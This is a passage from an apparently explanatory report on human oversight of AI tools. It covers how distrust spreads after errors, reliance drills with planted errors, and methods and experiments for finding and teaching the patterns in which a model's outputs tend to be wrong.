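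Mistakes on the easy crop had a different effect and sometimes led people to delegate more predictions for the hard crop. Erlei and colleagues found that people also responded to how well the AI did on each crop, rather than forming a single opinion of it. But its performance on one crop still affected how people judged it on the other, and the direction of that effect depended on which crop they could predict well themselves.

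Several differences could explain why distrust seemed to spread here but not in the spacecraft simulator. The farmers had to commit themselves before seeing the AI's prediction, so they had little to rely on besides a general impression, whereas the simulator's operators could check each diagnosis against the readings. The farmers' two tasks were also much alike, while noticing a fault and diagnosing it are separate jobs. Finally, a spillover of 11 percentage points was detectable with about 100 people in each group, but would not have been with 11 or 12.

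Distrust that spreads beyond the failure pattern could cancel out the benefit of failure-specific training. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the trained reviewer made 72 wrong decisions, compared with 88 for the untrained one, and overrode only 2% of correct outputs outside the pattern. If distrust raised that rate to about 4.5%, with d′ unchanged, the total would return to 88. This small increase is enough because the pattern covers so few cases. Erlei and colleagues give a similar warning about a radiologist who sees an AI fail on rare diseases and then uses it less for common ones.

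The order of events may make this more likely. Erlei and colleagues cite several studies in which people reacted more strongly to early errors than to later ones, and others in which people who saw an algorithm err stopped using it, even though it outperformed them. *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (International Communication Association, 2016) describes an experiment on scheduling hospital operating rooms in which people who had received bad advice were less likely to return to an automated adviser than to a human one.

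A course that opens with planted failures therefore risks giving new staff a worse opinion of a tool than it deserves. Reichenbach's students recovered their trust only after a long run of correct diagnoses. Planting two failures in ten cases, as in the spacecraft study, would suggest a 20% error rate for a tool that may be wrong on 5% of real cases. Trainers could include enough correct outputs to show where the tool is reliable, and score needless overrides as well as missed errors. They also have to test the tool first, so that they plant only failures it really produces.

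### Planted errors after training

Employers could keep planting errors once staff are using the tool on real cases. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises in which an investigator secretly makes the AI's advice worse and watches whether the user rejects it. Companies already do something similar when they send employees fake scam emails to see who clicks the link.

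The investigator first decides what kind of error to plant. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone, so the error must be one that the user could have avoided without the AI. It must be serious enough to matter but should not be too obvious. The investigator can edit an output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini, instructed to mislead, gives a wrong answer to a medical exam question about an unusual heart sound, although it normally answers that question correctly.

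The next step is to assess the risks. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it makes sense only if the investigator can stop the error before it harms anyone. Hospital managers could avoid running drills during emergencies or allow doctors to suspend them. For the most dangerous systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

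After the drill, the investigator makes sure no error has slipped through and tells the user what happened. A user who accepted the bad advice first gets a simple warning, and a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the employer may need to redesign the work or withdraw the AI.

Some doctors use a language model to draft emails to patients. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a small medical error in perhaps one draft in a thousand and blocking the email if the doctor tries to send it. This could reveal when doctors look at a draft without noticing what it says, because they will probably miss the error.

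The procedure has limits both as a measure of reliance and as training. As a measure, it records only the catch rate, so a doctor who distrusts and rewrites every draft will pass every drill. Hunter and colleagues agree that under-reliance should be tested separately.

Rare drills also provide little evidence about individuals. A doctor who handles 40 drafts a day for 250 days a year would meet about ten planted errors. If the doctor caught seven, the 95% interval for the true catch rate would be about 40% to 89%. That is too wide to judge one doctor fairly, though pooled results from a large department could be informative.

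Drills give people immediate feedback on errors that might otherwise remain hidden for years. But if learning is as specific as it was in the simulator, people will mainly get better at catching the errors that investigators think of planting. The errors a model makes when instructed to may also differ from those it makes on its own.

Hunter and colleagues also discuss possible harm to staff, who may become anxious that a trick could come at any moment, switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor, or grow too suspicious of good advice. The proposed remedy is a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose and remind staff that the AI is often useful.

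The paper outlines, but does not report, a test of whether drills work. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors with feedback. The researchers would compare over-reliance between the two AI groups, along with overall scores in case the drill made people reject too much good advice. An optional fourth group would get the planted errors without feedback, to show whether the feedback matters. An hour is too short to show whether the effect lasts from one drill to the next, a gap that would average five weeks for the doctor with 40 drafts a day.

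## Finding failure patterns worth teaching

Trainers need to know where a tool goes wrong before they can describe its errors or plant realistic ones. They can run it on cases with known answers, collect the wrong outputs, sort them into groups and describe each group. They then decide which descriptions to teach. The test cases must not come from the tool's training data, because a tool usually does better on cases it was trained on.

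### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues judge each group by two numbers. Coverage is the share of all the tool's errors that fall within the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of correct ones. If W is the set of cases the tool got wrong, C the set it got right and G the group, then:

coverage = |G ∩ W| ÷ |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| ÷ |G ∩ C|

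(The bars mean "the number of cases in", and G ∩ W contains the cases that are in both G and W.)

Suppose a welfare office tests a tool on 1,000 old benefit applications and the tool gets 100 of them wrong. The staff look at three groups, which overlap. (The figures are invented.)

| Group of applicants | Wrong | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income varies from month to month | 60 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
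| Any earned income | 75 | 625 | 75% | 0.12 |
| Wages in a foreign currency | 3 | 1 | 3% | 3.00 |

The first group is worth teaching. The second group covers more of the errors, but only because it includes most of the applicants. The tool is wrong on 10.7% of applicants in that group, compared with 10% of all applicants, so a warning about earned income would be little better than a warning about every application. The third group is too rare to matter, since catching every error in it would still leave 97 of the 100 errors undetected. Four cases are also too few to estimate precisely how often the tool fails on foreign wages, since the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%.

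Stringham and colleagues set their cut-off at an error ratio of 0.5, meaning the tool is wrong on at least one case in three. They add that a ratio of 0.33, or one case in four, may deserve attention in medicine. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 cases, a lower threshold also broke even at about one wrong case in four when both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore fairly strict. It would exclude the failure pattern in the invented mammography example, where the software was wrong on 3 out of 10 images of very dense breasts, an error ratio of 0.43.

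### Comparing cases by known labels

The easiest way to form groups is to use information already in the records, such as age, type of income or the machine that took an image. Someone then compares the error rates for cases with and without each property and looks for large gaps.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 160 questions, each about a code hidden in a document full of linked tables. It was wrong on 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of those that required a short one. These rates imply that long chains accounted for 52 of the 58 errors, a coverage of 90% with an error ratio of 1.9. The pattern is this clear because the researchers built the difficulty into the questions, and few real patterns will be as clear.

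Comparing labels reveals only patterns that somebody thought to record. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that developers would have to anticipate every relevant type of error. *Domino* (2022) describes a pattern they could easily overlook. Models that look for collapsed lungs in X-rays often make mistakes when the image shows no chest drain. Drains are part of the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the models tend to miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A hospital that doesn't record drains alongside its X-rays could not find this pattern by comparing labels.

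### Clustering similar cases

Clustering does not need labels. A program turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, and then looks for regions with many errors.

The best-known version for training people is in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Their program looks for regions where people should change how they use the AI. In one experiment, it aimed for regions that contained 1% to 20% of the cases and where the same advice, either to use the AI or to ignore it, was right at least 80% of the time. The program adds the region that would improve decisions most, then searches for the next.

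Calculating that improvement requires data on how well people do without the AI and when they already rely on it. The program can therefore skip cases where the AI often fails but people do no better, or where people already ignore the AI. Coverage and error ratio don't account for either factor.

A language model then describes each region after reading short captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The program looks for an outside case that fits the description and an inside case that doesn't, adds both to the examples and asks for a new description. One region contained images of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic because the captions mentioned only what was in the picture. The program found a busy city street that resembled the description, and the next versions specified that the highway was uncongested. In another test, the language model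 called a set of apple pictures "fruit" when it was given no outside examples and "apple" when it was given some.

Finding the right region was harder than describing it. Mozannar and colleagues planted regions of good and bad performance in three datasets and measured how closely the program's regions matched them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the program scored 0.02 for road images, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Earlier clustering methods also struggled, finding the true groups in at most 23% of the settings tested in *Domino*.

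### Asking a language model to describe the errors

A trainer can also paste the cases the AI got wrong into a prompt and ask a language model what they have in common. Because this prompt contains only errors, the model may pick out a feature that is just as common among correct outputs. The trainer can instead include both correct and incorrect cases and ask how they differ.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to name the first major mistake in each wrong answer and sort the mistakes into categories. About 7,000 failures by 83 models produced 17 categories, including computation errors and missing required elements. The categories describe the mistake, not the kind of case it occurs in, so they don't help a reviewer predict which cases will go wrong. A reviewer could still use them to decide what to check in an output, for example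 whether it answers every part of the question.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to write the test questions. The program alternates between new topics and variations on questions that the tested model got wrong. It then clusters the failures and describes each cluster by comparing borderline failures with similar questions that the tested model got right. Human raters gave the descriptions average scores of 4.3 to 4.5, apparently out of five, for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But because the program searches for failures, its results can't show how common a pattern is in everyday use. For the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the cases belonged to no cluster.

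### How well the methods recover known patterns

Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on patterns they already knew from labels. The labels were skills in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, and subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The language model o3-mini rated how well each description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's.

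| Errors by (number of known patterns) | Prompt with errors only | Prompt with errors and correct cases | Mozannar's clustering | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths (1) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5, school maths (5) | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school maths (7) | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school maths (4) | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school maths (7) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
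| GPT-3.5, exam maths (5) | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, exam health (2) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

(Mapper graphs are another clustering method, which merges neighbouring clusters that contain many errors.)

The simple prompt scored close to 4 on school maths and 4.5 on exam maths. Mozannar's clustering never scored above 3.25, even in a variant that included the tested model's written reasoning. Clustering itself may not explain the low scores, since mapper graphs did as well as the simple prompt on exam maths, though they did very badly on health.

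Stringham and colleagues checked the descriptions by hand and found that those that scored 4 generally had enough detail to teach from, while those that scored 3 often left out something essential. One known failure pattern was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that scored 2 mentioned fractions but stressed "addition and subtraction", so reviewers who learned it would have doubted the AI on the wrong problems.

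The scores may also overstate how well the methods work. The researchers gave at least two of the methods the number of patterns to look for, which an employer would not know. They also scored only how well a method matched each known pattern, so adding false patterns did not lower its score.

The prompt that included correct cases did worse than the simple prompt in six of the seven rows. Trainers still need the correct cases to calculate the error ratio of a pattern the language model suggests.

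### Patterns that arise by chance

Anyone who compares dozens of groups will find some with high error rates through luck alone. Repantis and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in one half of their questions and checked them on the other half. The gap in error rates between long and short chains was 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. The three largest gaps all shrank in the second half, while three smaller ones grew. A trainer who quotes the error rate from the data used to find a pattern will tend to overstate that rate.

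The same procedure confirmed no patterns in Claude's answers to two public question sets, although the researchers tried 7 possible labels on one and 41 on the other. The errors may still have followed a pattern that the procedure missed, because the sets contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of this size, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and its success rate reached 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points.

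Larger samples make failure patterns easier to detect. If the AI is wrong in 55% of cases with a pattern and 40% of cases without it, a standard test needs about 340 cases in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the pattern was chosen in advance and appears in half the cases. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 770 cases, and searching through many possible patterns takes more cases than testing one.

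### Do newer models have fewer patterns?

At the 0.5 cut-off, GPT-3.5 had five teachable patterns on the school maths set, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A reviewer who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no guidance on nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. The researchers excluded a skill with 0% accuracy from the count as an outlier. But if the answer key was right, an employer would want to warn staff about that skill.

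Both models date from 2024 or earlier and are now well out of date. Huang and colleagues found five clusters of failures for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5. The error rate on the questions also fell, from 75% to 29%, and having far fewer failures to cluster could explain most of the drop in clusters. GPT-5.2 had ten clusters when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 wrote the questions instead, so the number evidently depends on the search as well as on the model. For Mistral's small models, the number of clusters was 16 in both 2023 and December 2025, even though the error rate fell from 81% to 57%.

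The remaining patterns may also be more obscure. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Teaching this pattern would help a chemist who uses the model for that work, but few other people would encounter it.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that when larger, more capable models fail, a larger share of the error often comes from random variation rather than a systematic tendency. Random errors are harder to teach, but they can still be concentrated in one kind of case. If a tool gets irregular incomes wrong half the time, entirely at random, its error ratio for that group is 1. Reviewers can learn to check those applications without knowing what the mistake will be.

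### What makes a pattern usable

Reviewers must be able to recognise the pattern from what they see on the screen. Participants in Mozannar's study had to decide whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. They read in a summary of the AI's performance that it was right on 62% of images with one to four traffic lights and 86% of images with none. They couldn't use these figures to decide when to doubt the AI, because they would first have had to know whether there was a traffic light. The summary also included an accuracy of 75% for daytime or overcast weather, conditions they could at least have recognised.

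*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) used the standard that a description should let another person quickly decide whether a new image belongs to the group. "Tennis rackets without people" would pass. A trainer can test this by asking a few reviewers to sort 20 cases into those that fit and those that don't. If they disagree, the description is too vague, even if the cluster behind it is accurate. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, people seem to have applied a description of sociology questions to questions about moral scenarios, and their predictions for those questions got worse.

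The pattern must also be rare among correct outputs. A pattern such as "complex problems" might cover most of a tool's errors, but it would also cover many correct outputs, so reviewers taught it would behave much like reviewers given a general warning.

Finally, the list must be short enough to remember. Stringham and colleagues expect five patterns to be a greater burden than one, but they did not test how many patterns people can use. Merging overlapping patterns is an easy way to shorten a list. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains of lookups, so one lesson would have covered all five. Trainers can then rank the remaining patterns by coverage and stop when the next one would cover too few additional errors to justify the effort.

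Even a pattern that meets all these conditions is useful only if the reviewer has a better way to decide. If staff are as bad as the tool at assessing irregular incomes, the office should send those applications to a specialist or ask for more documents.

### When the list goes out of date

A new version of a tool can remove a failure pattern, and we have seen that training reviewers on an outdated list can lead to more wrong decisions than no training. Versions of the same model can also differ a good deal. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash and left its reasoning incomplete less often. A lesson about checking arithmetic would therefore be more useful to people who use Flash.

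Huang and colleagues found that several weaknesses persisted across successive versions of the GPT and Mistral models, though often in altered form. Trainers therefore have no good reason to discard their whole list of failure patterns after an update, or to assume that it still holds.

The list can also go out of date when the tool stays the same but the people it assesses change. Suppose the share of applicants with irregular incomes falls from 12% to 2%, and the tool's error rate in each group stays the same. The pattern's coverage drops from 60% to about 18%, while its error ratio remains 1. Reviewers should still doubt the tool on those applications, but the lesson now prevents far fewer errors, and the training time may be better spent on another pattern. If the share instead rises to 30%, coverage exceeds 80%.

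The error ratio can change too if the new cases differ in ways that affect the tool. A model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs might do well on a ward where most patients with the condition already have a drain. If the hospital starts using it in the emergency department, where almost none of these patients do, the model could miss many more cases. The software version would be the same, so a policy of retesting only after updates would not catch the problem.

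### Rare errors

As tools improve, reviewers meet fewer errors, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target but did not change d′, a measure of how well they could distinguish displays with a target from those without.

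The finding suggests another benefit of teaching patterns, though the size of the effect may differ because checking an AI's output is a different task from looking for an object. The welfare tool is wrong on 10% of all applications but on 50% of those with irregular incomes. A reviewer who knows this is looking for something common in those files, even though errors are rare overall.

Rare errors are also hard for trainers to find. If a type of application makes up 0.4% of the caseload, a test on 1,000 cases will include about four, too few to establish a pattern. Trainers can add cases of a type they suspect, or collect real errors over a longer period, but errors on a type that nobody suspects may go unnoticed for years.

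### When to retest and retrain

An employer should retest the tool after every new version and whenever it starts to assess different people or use different equipment or forms. A quick check of each pattern is enough to begin with. The welfare office, for example, could take 50 new applications with irregular incomes, establish the right answers and count the tool's errors. It would keep the lesson if it found 19 or more errors, and otherwise withdraw it and look for new patterns.

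This rule separates a pattern that still has an error rate of 50% from one that has fallen to 25%, roughly the break-even point when missed errors and wrong overrides are equally harmful. In either case, the office has only about a 3% chance of choosing wrongly. If missed errors are worse, it should keep the lesson at lower error rates. These figures are calculated and do not come from a trial of the rule.

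Such applications make up 12% of the caseload, so it takes about 420 applications to find 50 of them. Foreign wages appear in only four applications per 1,000, so the same check would take 12,500 applications, which is another reason not to teach that pattern.

The quick check cannot reveal new patterns outside the irregular-income applications. The tool is wrong on one in 22 of the other applications, so a sample of 50 would contain about two errors. The office would need to check about 660 to find 30 errors, which is still a small number to sort into groups. It could run this larger search after a major update, after a failed quick check, or when the errors reviewers catch start to come from a different kind of application.

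If the list changes, reviewers need new training that tells them which old advice to drop. If it doesn't change, a short practice session may still help them keep looking for rare errors. Most of the remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 failed, but brief periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. Reviewers could practise on a small batch of old cases, many of which the AI got wrong, and see the right answer after each one.

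## Experiments that taught people where a model fails

Finding a model's failure patterns is only worthwhile if people who learn them make better decisions. Researchers have taught these patterns through examples, written rules and practice, and have also tried putting a cue on each case so that people have less to remember. Most of these experiments date from before 2025 and used AI that is now obsolete, so they are better evidence of how people learn about a tool's errors than of how much today's reviewers would gain.

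### Working out the pattern from examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, let people discover the patterns for themselves. They asked 150 online workers questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could answer themselves or press a button to let an AI answer. The passages covered 11 topics, including musicians, films and soccer. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

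Fifty people trained on nine examples, each from a different topic. For each one, they answered a question, then saw the right answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two contrasting passages that marked the edge of the topic, along with a list of typical words. Finally they wrote down what they had learned, ideally something like "the AI is bad at soccer". Another 50 people studied 18 examples with important words highlighted but without the contrasting passages. The last 50 had no training, and their session was about half as long. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback, and the AI was wrong on eight of them.

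| | Contrasting examples | Highlighted words | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People who wrote accurate lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

(The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the right one. The AI alone scored 46.7.)

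The group shown contrasting examples did about as well overall as the untrained group, even though only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Because the groups differed in both training and information, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training.

On the questions they answered themselves, people with contrasting examples scored 10 points higher than untrained people. The researchers conclude that training helped them recognise when they could do better than the AI. Another possible explanation is that untrained people left a question to the AI whenever its answer matched their own, because pressing the button was quicker than entering the answer. The researchers use this habit to explain why the untrained group scored higher on questions left to the AI. It would also have removed some of that group's best answers from the questions they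 answered themselves.

Of the 50 people given contrasting examples, 25 drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians), too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but they may have been better readers to begin with.

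Even people with accurate lessons didn't use them well. Their choices of which questions to leave to the AI scored 53.4, compared with about 46.7 for choosing at random. Following the lessons consistently would have scored far higher, because the AI never failed on its good topics. The participants hadn't forgotten the lessons, since the screen showed their own notes throughout the test.

### Written rules with practice

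Because so many people failed to find the patterns, Mozannar and colleagues wrote them out in their 2023 study, using the clustering program described in the previous section. The training had ten short lessons for one task and seven for another. In each lesson, participants decided a case with the AI's answer available and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the group of cases it came from, along with how accurate people and the AI were on that group and whether to use or ignore the AI there. They could also browse other cases from the group. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

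In one task, participants said whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation for each answer. Each condition had about 50 participants, who judged 20 images or answered 15 questions. Whenever a case fitted a known pattern, some groups also saw an on-screen recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

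| | Accuracy on road images | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| On-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

On the road images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Trained people also took less time per image, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. But the comparison group had no training of equal length. They went straight to the test after reading the summary of the AI's performance that everyone read.

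The group in the last row is a better comparison because its members also practised on example cases and received feedback. People with the full lessons scored 2.2 points higher than this group, with a rough 95% interval of −1.5 to 5.9 points, so the descriptions may have added a lot or nothing. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task can't explain the whole benefit, since practice alone didn't produce a significant gain. That doesn't follow, because the two trained groups did not differ significantly. Their practice cases also came from different methods of finding patterns, so the descriptions were not the only difference between the groups.

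On the exam questions, the lessons made no measurable difference. One likely reason is that people were much worse at the questions than GPT-3.5. Someone who gets 53% right alone gains from ignoring the AI on a topic only if the AI gets less than 53% right on it. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which warned people about some errors without any training. Stringham and colleagues suspect that the descriptions were at fault, because the clustering program did poorly at recovering patterns they already knew. All three factors may have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

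### Looking for the AI's mistakes

A trainer can ask people to find and correct the AI's mistakes instead of teaching them patterns. He, Bharos and Gadiraju called this debugging in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) and tested it on 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 80% of the test reviews and highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each prediction.

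Participants judged ten reviews, trained on eight more, and then judged another ten. Three groups debugged each training review by checking the highlighted words, correcting the highlighting and saying whether the AI's advice was right, and they received feedback after each one. These groups saw the training reviews in different orders. A fourth group judged the same number of reviews without debugging or feedback. The training times were therefore closer to equal than in either study by Mozannar, although debugging a review probably takes longer than judging it.

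| Groups that debugged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Relative AI reliance (switched when the AI's advice was right) | 38% | 30% |
| Relative self-reliance (kept their own answer when it was right) | 64% | 61% |

People became less willing to accept good advice and no better at resisting bad advice. Relative AI reliance fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's worst cases first. He et al. suspect that these cases gave people a bad first impression of the AI.

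However, debugging may not have caused the decline. The researchers compared the changes in all four groups, including the one that never debugged, and found no significant differences. Participants may have got tired, since the study took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30. The safest reading is that debugging showed no benefit and may have done harm.

Debugging was also closer to practising general scepticism than to failure-specific training. The researchers balanced the training reviews by whether the highlighting was helpful and whether the advice was right, but the wrong cases did not illustrate a particular failure pattern. The AI was wrong on half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the test reviews. Participants already underestimated the AI and did not need more reasons to doubt it. After the first ten reviews, they estimated on average that it had been right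 on 5.8, when it had been right on eight.

All participants also read guidelines for spotting fake reviews, taken from a 2020 study by Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan on tutorials. According to He and colleagues, that study found the guidelines very useful for the task. But such guidelines teach people to judge reviews, not to predict where the AI will fail. Someone who gets better at the task can catch more of the AI's errors without knowing anything about the AI. If a course taught both, researchers would need a comparison group that learned only the task to tell which part helped.

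### Applying a pattern too widely

In a 2025 study by Stringham and colleagues, 18 of 20 participants got better at predicting a language model's failures after lessons. The study is also the clearest example of what can go wrong when people learn written patterns. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They judged the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

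The average improvement was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, and the others by 11. The results varied much more by subject.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | +74 |
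| Sociology | 33% | 67% | +34 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | +32 |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% | −19 |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | −42 |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | −52 |

(Predictions improved in six other subjects and stayed the same in one.)

The taught descriptions mentioned nearly all of the subjects that improved and none of the four that got worse. One description said that the model did well on questions related to sociology. Participants seem to have decided that this included moral scenarios, which describe how people behave. The model was weak on moral scenarios, but participants predicted that it would fail on only three of them after the training, down from 16 before.

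With statistics and machine learning, participants over-applied a different description, and the result was under-reliance rather than over-reliance. The description warned that the model was weak at mathematical questions with calculations. After reading it, participants expected the model to succeed on fewer questions in both subjects, though it could handle many of them. There were apparently only about 25 predictions on moral scenarios in each round, but a fall from 16 to 3 is hard to explain by chance alone.

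The study also included five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, for which the right response was "uncertain". After the training, participants recognised only 63% of these cases. In the rest, they presumably applied a lesson that didn't fit or trusted their own guess.

These questions may also have inflated the overall improvement. Nobody answered them correctly before the training, when participants had no descriptions to compare them with. If they made up a quarter of the test and counted towards the main score, as the design suggests, the rise from 0% to 63% would have added about 16 points, which is most of the average gain. Part of the improvement would then show only that people had learned when to choose "uncertain".

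The 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues offers a simple model of how people come to over-apply a lesson. It assumes that people remember each teaching example and compare new cases with it. They apply the lesson from example zᵢ to a new case z if the two are similar enough:

K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ

Here K measures similarity, and γᵢ is the least similarity a person requires before applying a lesson. If several lessons apply, the person follows the majority, giving more weight to the most similar examples. If none applies, the person relies on what they believed before the training. A person who sets γ too low applies the lesson to cases where it isn't true, and one who sets it too high doesn't apply it to some cases where it is true.

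The researchers simulated learners who started out relying on the AI too much. After 30 lessons, learners with the right values of γ, which sets how far each lesson applies, came within about 6 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. Those with random errors in γ came within about 10 points, and those without lessons within about 17, so the errors removed about a third of the lessons' benefit. People may do worse than the simulated learners if their errors tend to go in one direction rather than being random.

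In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, over-applying the training could erase its benefit. Failure-specific training reduced wrong decisions from 88 to 72, but we assumed that the reviewer always recognised the pattern. If the reviewer also lowered their threshold on one in six of the cases outside that pattern, the total would return to 88. At 37% of those cases, it would reach about 107, compared with 100 under general scepticism. Over-application does much less damage when missed errors are worse than wrong overrides. If a missed error is three times as bad, the reviewer could lower the threshold on nearly every case before losing the whole benefit.

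Trainers can try to keep people from over-applying a pattern by teaching where it ends. In the 2021 study, 25 people wrote accurate lessons after seeing contrasting examples, compared with 14 in the group without them (p = 0.02). The two groups also had different teaching examples, so the contrast may not be the only reason for the difference. A trainer could add near misses to the practice cases, such as a moral scenario after a sociology question, and tell people when they have applied the wrong lesson. None of these studies tested whether that works.

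### A cue on the case itself

Software can recognise the pattern for reviewers and mark the cases that fit. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested this in *Warnings and Endorsements* for outliers, which are cases unlike those in the AI's training data. For example, if an AI that predicts rents had learned only from flats of 30 to 120 square metres, its prediction for a flat of 200 square metres would need more correction than its prediction for one of 70.

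In the first experiment, people did not vary their adjustments to the AI's predictions enough between outliers and ordinary cases. Those who saw both kinds of case ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind. This is another sign that people find it hard to vary how much they rely on the AI from case to case, even when they are willing to correct it.

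The researchers then added a warning to outliers, an endorsement to ordinary cases, or both.

| Cue | Reduction in distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warning on outliers | 35% |
| Endorsement of ordinary cases | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

If each cue had removed its share independently, the two together would have removed 53% (1 − 0.65 × 0.72). The actual figure is close to that, so the endorsements seem to have added something the warnings didn't provide. People also need to know when to leave the AI's output alone, though most discussions of oversight concentrate on warnings.

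The cues didn't solve the whole problem. Without them, people who saw both kinds of case were 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best prediction as people who saw one kind. A 49% reduction would bring this down to 1.2 to 1.4 times, if the figures carry over from the first experiment to the second. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports a third experiment in which the cues also helped with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data, where a sharp line between outliers and ordinary cases makes least sense.

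These results concern adjustments to a number, so they can't be converted into a catch rate. An AI can also predict an outlier well and fail on a common case. A warning based only on the range of the training data would miss a pattern of failures on common cases, such as a tool's errors on irregular incomes.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, based their cue on the AI's actual mistakes. Their 272 participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, with about 50 participants in each of five groups. One group worked without AI. The others saw the AI's predictions with different information about its performance:

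- no further information
- a statement before the task that the AI was 80% accurate
- the AI's confidence in each prediction
- the AI's accuracy for similar people, along with its overall accuracy

The researchers produced the last of these by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for the relevant group. All participants had the same ten practice cases with feedback.

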